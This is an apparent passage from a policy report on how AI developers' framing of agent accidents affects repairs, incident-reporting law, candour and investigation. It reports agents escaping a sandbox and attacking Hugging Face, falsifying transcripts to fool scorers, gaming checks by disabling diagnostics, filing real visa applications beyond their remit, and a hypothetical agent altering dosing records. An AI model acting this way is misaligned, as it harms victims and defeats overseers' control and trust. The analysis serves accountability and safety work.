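After an accident, a customer deciding whether to keep an AI agent wants to know if the accident will happen again. That depends on whether anyone found and repaired the causes. The company's description of the accident may affect that work by influencing which causes engineers repair, whether a regulator receives a report, how frankly employees write about risks, and whether outsiders can check the company's account.

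### Diagnosis: repairing only the cause that the company named

A company that thinks its model misbehaved will probably retrain the model. If it thinks its controls failed, it is more likely to restrict the model's permissions, improve monitoring or change who can halt a test. Many accidents have both causes, and a company that names only one may not fix the other.

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that saying OpenAI's agents "went rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place. That description suggests that the solution is a better-behaved model. DeBardeleben would instead ask how an agent trying to pass a test came to have power over another company's systems.

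DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent told to rescue a failing physics simulation. The agent could make the program finish by adding artificial damping, loosening the required precision or switching off a diagnostic check. Any of these would complete the task while hiding a real physical error. If engineers trained the agent not to loosen the precision, it might switch off the check instead. DeBardeleben recommends that the process that proposes an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it, which would guard against all three shortcuts.

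Security specialists also emphasize controls. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, who advises the cybersecurity firm's clients. He said OpenAI knew that its agents were exploiting an internal software store but did not add the monitoring needed to catch later attempts, which he called "nothing short of negligence". However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

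The nine company statements compared earlier offer some evidence that companies fix the cause they name. Amazon blamed access settings and changed how it reviews access. Google said its model had acted appropriately and announced no change to it. In May 2025 xAI blamed an unreviewed change to Grok's prompt and promised to review such changes. Two months later, however, a different piece of code gave Grok bad instructions.

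This evidence doesn't show that the descriptions caused the repairs. A company may find the cause first, then describe and repair it accurately, and it may also make repairs it never announces. OpenAI and Anthropic are counterexamples. In later accounts, after investigating for a month or more, they blamed both the models and their own decisions, and their repairs addressed both. The danger is probably greatest when a company settles on an explanation within days and stops investigating.

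### Reporting: when a label determines whether the state hears of an accident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

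- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

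A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

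New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to a law firm's note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the version signed in December 2025 also covers incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does.

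The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes. The term covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

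Suppose a hospital uses an agent built on a frontier model to order medicines. The agent changes a figure in the dosing records, and a patient receives an overdose that permanently damages her kidneys. The agent had instructions not to touch those records, but an employee had given it an administrator's password and told it to clear a backlog "whatever it takes". A bug in the pharmacy's software then let the change through without a pharmacist's approval. The developer could truthfully emphasise any of these facts.

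| Developer's description | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control: the agent ignored its limits | Report, because loss of control caused bodily injury | Report, because of serious harm to health |
| Misuse: the employee gave it the password | Probably no report, because one injury is far below the threshold for a catastrophe | Probably a report, because the agent at least indirectly led to the harm |
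| Software fault: the pharmacy's program had a bug | Probably no report | Probably a report, unless the agent's part was trivial |

SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so the developer is the first to judge whether it happened. A developer that wants to avoid reporting an accident has a reason to blame the employee or the pharmacy's software. In a negligence case over the same accident, however, the developer might gain by saying that the agent had surprised everyone.

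The description can matter even in a disaster. If an agent acting alone carried out a cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage, the attack would meet the threshold. If a criminal supervised the agent throughout, the definition's cyberattack clause would not apply, because a human had oversight. A developer could also argue that an unforeseeable disaster was never a "foreseeable and material risk". Regulators might reject such a convenient argument, but it has some basis in the text.

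The Hugging Face breach was an early test of the California law. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told legislators in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative conclusion in July. Nobody was hurt, so only the rule on deception could apply, and they thought it would be hard to prove that the breach demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. But the agents were mostly trying to fool the test's scoring software, so it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI.

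KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a different reason, which is that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This reading is too broad because the exclusion appears only in the rule on deception and covers only tests meant to elicit deception. OpenAI was measuring hacking skill.

The law did not cover the breach because no one was injured, so OpenAI's choice of words made little difference. No public case shows a developer avoiding a report by changing how it labeled its system, though such a case would be hard to discover. Companies have also volunteered information. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form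 on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. OpenAI told European authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, and has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

SB 53 gives some protection against dishonest labels by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably include a sincere but one-sided account. An incident report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public cannot obtain the report through a records request, and even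 the copies sent to legislators may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025), so few outsiders could correct an incomplete description.

### Candour: warnings as evidence against the company

Risks are harder to repair if employees are afraid to write them down. In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue that "candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation". They reason that frank warnings help claimants prove a harm was foreseeable, and that juries may award punitive damages if a company knew of a danger and released its product anyway. They expect companies' lawyers to press for milder language. They also say companies would probably reply that they spoke openly about dangers and worked to reduce them.

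That reply works only if the company acted on its warnings. In the example from the theory section, a company that had said nothing in advance faced a 60 per cent chance of losing a $10 million negligence case, so it expected to pay $6 million. Suppose an engineer's memo had predicted the accident. If managers ignored the memo, the chance of losing rises to 75 per cent. If they responded with a sensible precaution, it falls to 40 per cent, because a court may find that the company took reasonable care.

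| Before the accident | Chance of losing | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|
| No memo | 60% | $6m |
| Memo, ignored | 75% | $7.5m |
| Memo, followed by a precaution | 40% | $4m |

In this example, discouraging the memo saves $1.5 million if managers would have ignored it, but costs $2 million if they would have acted. The precaution would probably also make an accident less likely. A lawyer who expects managers to ignore warnings therefore has a financial reason to discourage such memos, although such a company needs the warnings most.

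A specific warning to customers, such as telling a bookkeeper that an agent can delete the backup, is much more useful to a company in court than an executive's remark that AI could end the world. The remark gives the company almost no defence because it doesn't tell the bookkeeper about that risk. Failure to warn is itself a ground for product liability, so staying silent about a known defect is risky.

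Under a US federal rule of evidence, claimants generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. But courts have mostly applied this rule to the repair itself, not to the internal investigation that recommended it. Companies sometimes hire investigators through their lawyers so that they can claim legal privilege over the findings, but courts don't always accept the claim. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a large data breach.

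The best evidence that fear of lawsuits reduces candour comes from cybersecurity. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people with experience of how companies respond to data breaches. They found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing reports or recommendations, which made it harder for companies to learn from the breaches.

There is no comparable research on AI companies. VandeHei and Allen made a prediction, and Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in the same month. Arnold and Llerena identify a related problem: while disclosure is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. If only one company publishes a detailed account of its failures, it may look like the least safe in the industry.

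### Evidence: what outsiders can learn from the developer's records

After an accident, the developer usually holds the prompts, the model's written reasoning, the training records and the alarms its staff received. It can use this evidence to write an accurate account, but it also decides how much of the evidence others see.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much access matters. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about how it had compiled the data and noted that the data was incomplete. They learned on the third visit that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was the name of an agent, usually the one that had coordinated much of the work. They had thought it referred to a stage of a project. Without the later visits, even careful and independent investigators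 could have misunderstood who was organising the agents.

OpenAI set 26 June as the start of the period under investigation, although one of its own teams had noticed warning signs in May. It brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Mission Local reported in September that members of Congress had demanded important records with little success.

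Investigators who depend on a company's goodwill may also soften what they write. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge knowing that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A less scrupulous investigator could yield to the same pressure without disclosing it.

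Developers don't control all the evidence. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. Journalists found former employees and internal sources, and claimants can demand documents in a lawsuit. But a victim's records show what an agent did on the victim's computers, and reveal little about why it did so or what the developer already knew.

The public has read many extracts from the agents' messages and reasoning, but very little of what OpenAI's employees wrote when the alarms went off. A reporter working from that material will naturally write about the agents, so the imbalance can favour agent framing even if nobody intends it.

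### The opposite error: refusing to discuss what the model did

Some critics of agent framing insist that software merely follows its programming. That keeps attention on the company, but it can discourage engineers from asking why the model did something it had been told not to do. In the Hugging Face breach, some but not all of the agents refused to join the attack. A company that blamed only its network settings would have no reason to study why the agents behaved differently, and its next model might get around the new settings.

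Engineers can study misalignment without settling whether a model has a mind. DeBardeleben takes no position on AI consciousness and still regards alignment as essential. Engineers do need to make claims that others can test. "The agent ignored the limit in 14 of 20 reruns from the same point" is much easier to check than "the agent panicked." Anthropic used such reruns to correct its first explanation of why its models had attacked real systems.

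Retraining a model may change its behaviour, but it also doesn't hold the model to account. DeBardeleben points out that employees behave carefully partly because misconduct could end their careers, whereas a model has no career to lose. He warns against trying to create a similar fear in AI systems, because a model that valued its own survival might hide its faults or resist being switched off.

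An account of an accident can describe both the model's behaviour and the company's decisions if it states who or what took each action. In the hospital example, the developer could report that the agent used an administrator's password to change a dosing record, against its instructions, and did the same in 14 of 20 reruns. It could add that its testers had seen this behaviour in March and that its head of product released the agent anyway, without requiring a second approval for changes to medical records. Engineers need the details of the agent's behaviour to know what to retrain, and a court or regulator needs the details of the company's decisions to judge whether it took reasonable care. The hospital would be separately accountable for lending the password.

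### Independent investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States whether or not the airline or manufacturer agrees. It can demand evidence, and it determines the probable cause. Manufacturers and airlines take part because they know the aircraft best, but they can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them. The board also looks at training, maintenance and management, so the inquiry can continue after a finding of pilot error.

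No AI developer faces an equivalent body. GovAI notes that the European rules do not require an outside investigation, and the investigation of OpenAI was voluntary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

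The aviation model would be hard to apply to AI. Thousands of aircraft share a few designs, so one investigation can improve a whole fleet, but AI models change every few months. Investigators would probably also need the developer's computers and staff to run an unreleased model. However, they would not need the developer's permission to ask who had ignored an alarm, and that question was the biggest gap in the Hugging Face investigation.

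In November 2026, California's government recommended mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are still proposals. In Washington, a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Hoefer notes that the detailed federal practices published that month are voluntary.

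### Limits on using safety reports in court

Aviation law treats the conclusions of an accident investigation differently from its factual findings. Claimants suing for damages cannot use the safety board's report on the probable cause, but they can generally use its investigators' factual reports. They can also question witnesses and hire their own experts. Similarly, a 2005 American law protects the analyses of errors that hospitals send to approved safety organisations, but not the patient's original medical records.

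A law for AI could likewise keep a company's analysis of an accident out of court while leaving transcripts, alarms and earlier memos available to claimants. Broader protection would be dangerous because a company could hide its most damaging facts by putting them in a safety report. Even narrow protection can disadvantage an injured person, because the company's own analysis is sometimes the clearest explanation they could get, particularly when the technology is hard for outsiders to understand.

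Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can send confidential reports of dangerous events to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes. Engineers at AI companies could use a similar channel to give their accounts before their company settles on a public description.

Legal protection doesn't guarantee that people will report incidents. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospital staff had failed to report 86 per cent of the events in its sample that harmed patients, partly because they misunderstood what counted as harm. AI companies would have the same problem if their staff thought an agent's strange behaviour was normal for a test.

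### Preserving logs

Aircraft carry recorders because memories and company records are unreliable, but a recorder helps only if it keeps the data long enough. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, investigators could not recover the cockpit audio because the recorder held only two hours and had recorded over it. Later that year, Congress required new aircraft to have recorders that hold 25 hours.

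For an AI agent, the equivalent would include its instructions, transcript and permissions, any alarms, and what staff decided in response. The developer should also keep the exact version of the model, because investigators can't rerun the accident on a different one. SB 53 requires a company that redacts a published safety document to keep the redacted information for five years, but this rule does not cover incident logs.

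Keeping every log would be expensive and endanger users' privacy, since transcripts may contain medical or business secrets. A company could store routine logs for a few months and keep them longer after an alarm. This works only if someone takes the alarm seriously. IANS recommends deciding in advance which unexpected actions count as an incident, such as scanning a network or using someone else's password.

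### Fixed categories for incident reports

A better report form would have separate required fields for the harm, the model's behaviour, the user's instructions and each safeguard that failed, instead of a single choice between loss of control, misuse and software fault. The developer would then report the same facts about the hospital's accident, whichever one it preferred to emphasise. Europe's code of practice comes close to this, because it calls for companies to provide an analysis of both the model's outputs and any failure of the measures meant to contain them.

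The rule for when a company must report also needs to be simple. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may have to investigate whether its model was deceptive before it knows whether it must report, even though reports are meant to help answer such questions. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous abilities and failed safeguards even if nobody was hurt. This would produce many minor reports, so they suggest letting companies file less urgent ones periodically.

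Any fixed list will also go out of date. A form from 2024 would probably have had no field for agents recruiting one another through a secret message board. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let an agency revise the categories. In the meantime, a field for anything that doesn't fit would help.

Developers also cannot report incidents they don't see. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that also covers agents and openly available models. It cites University of Toronto research showing that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer may have no logs of its use, and a victim may be the first to notice a problem. California accepts reports from the public, but its emergency office has to review only those from developers.
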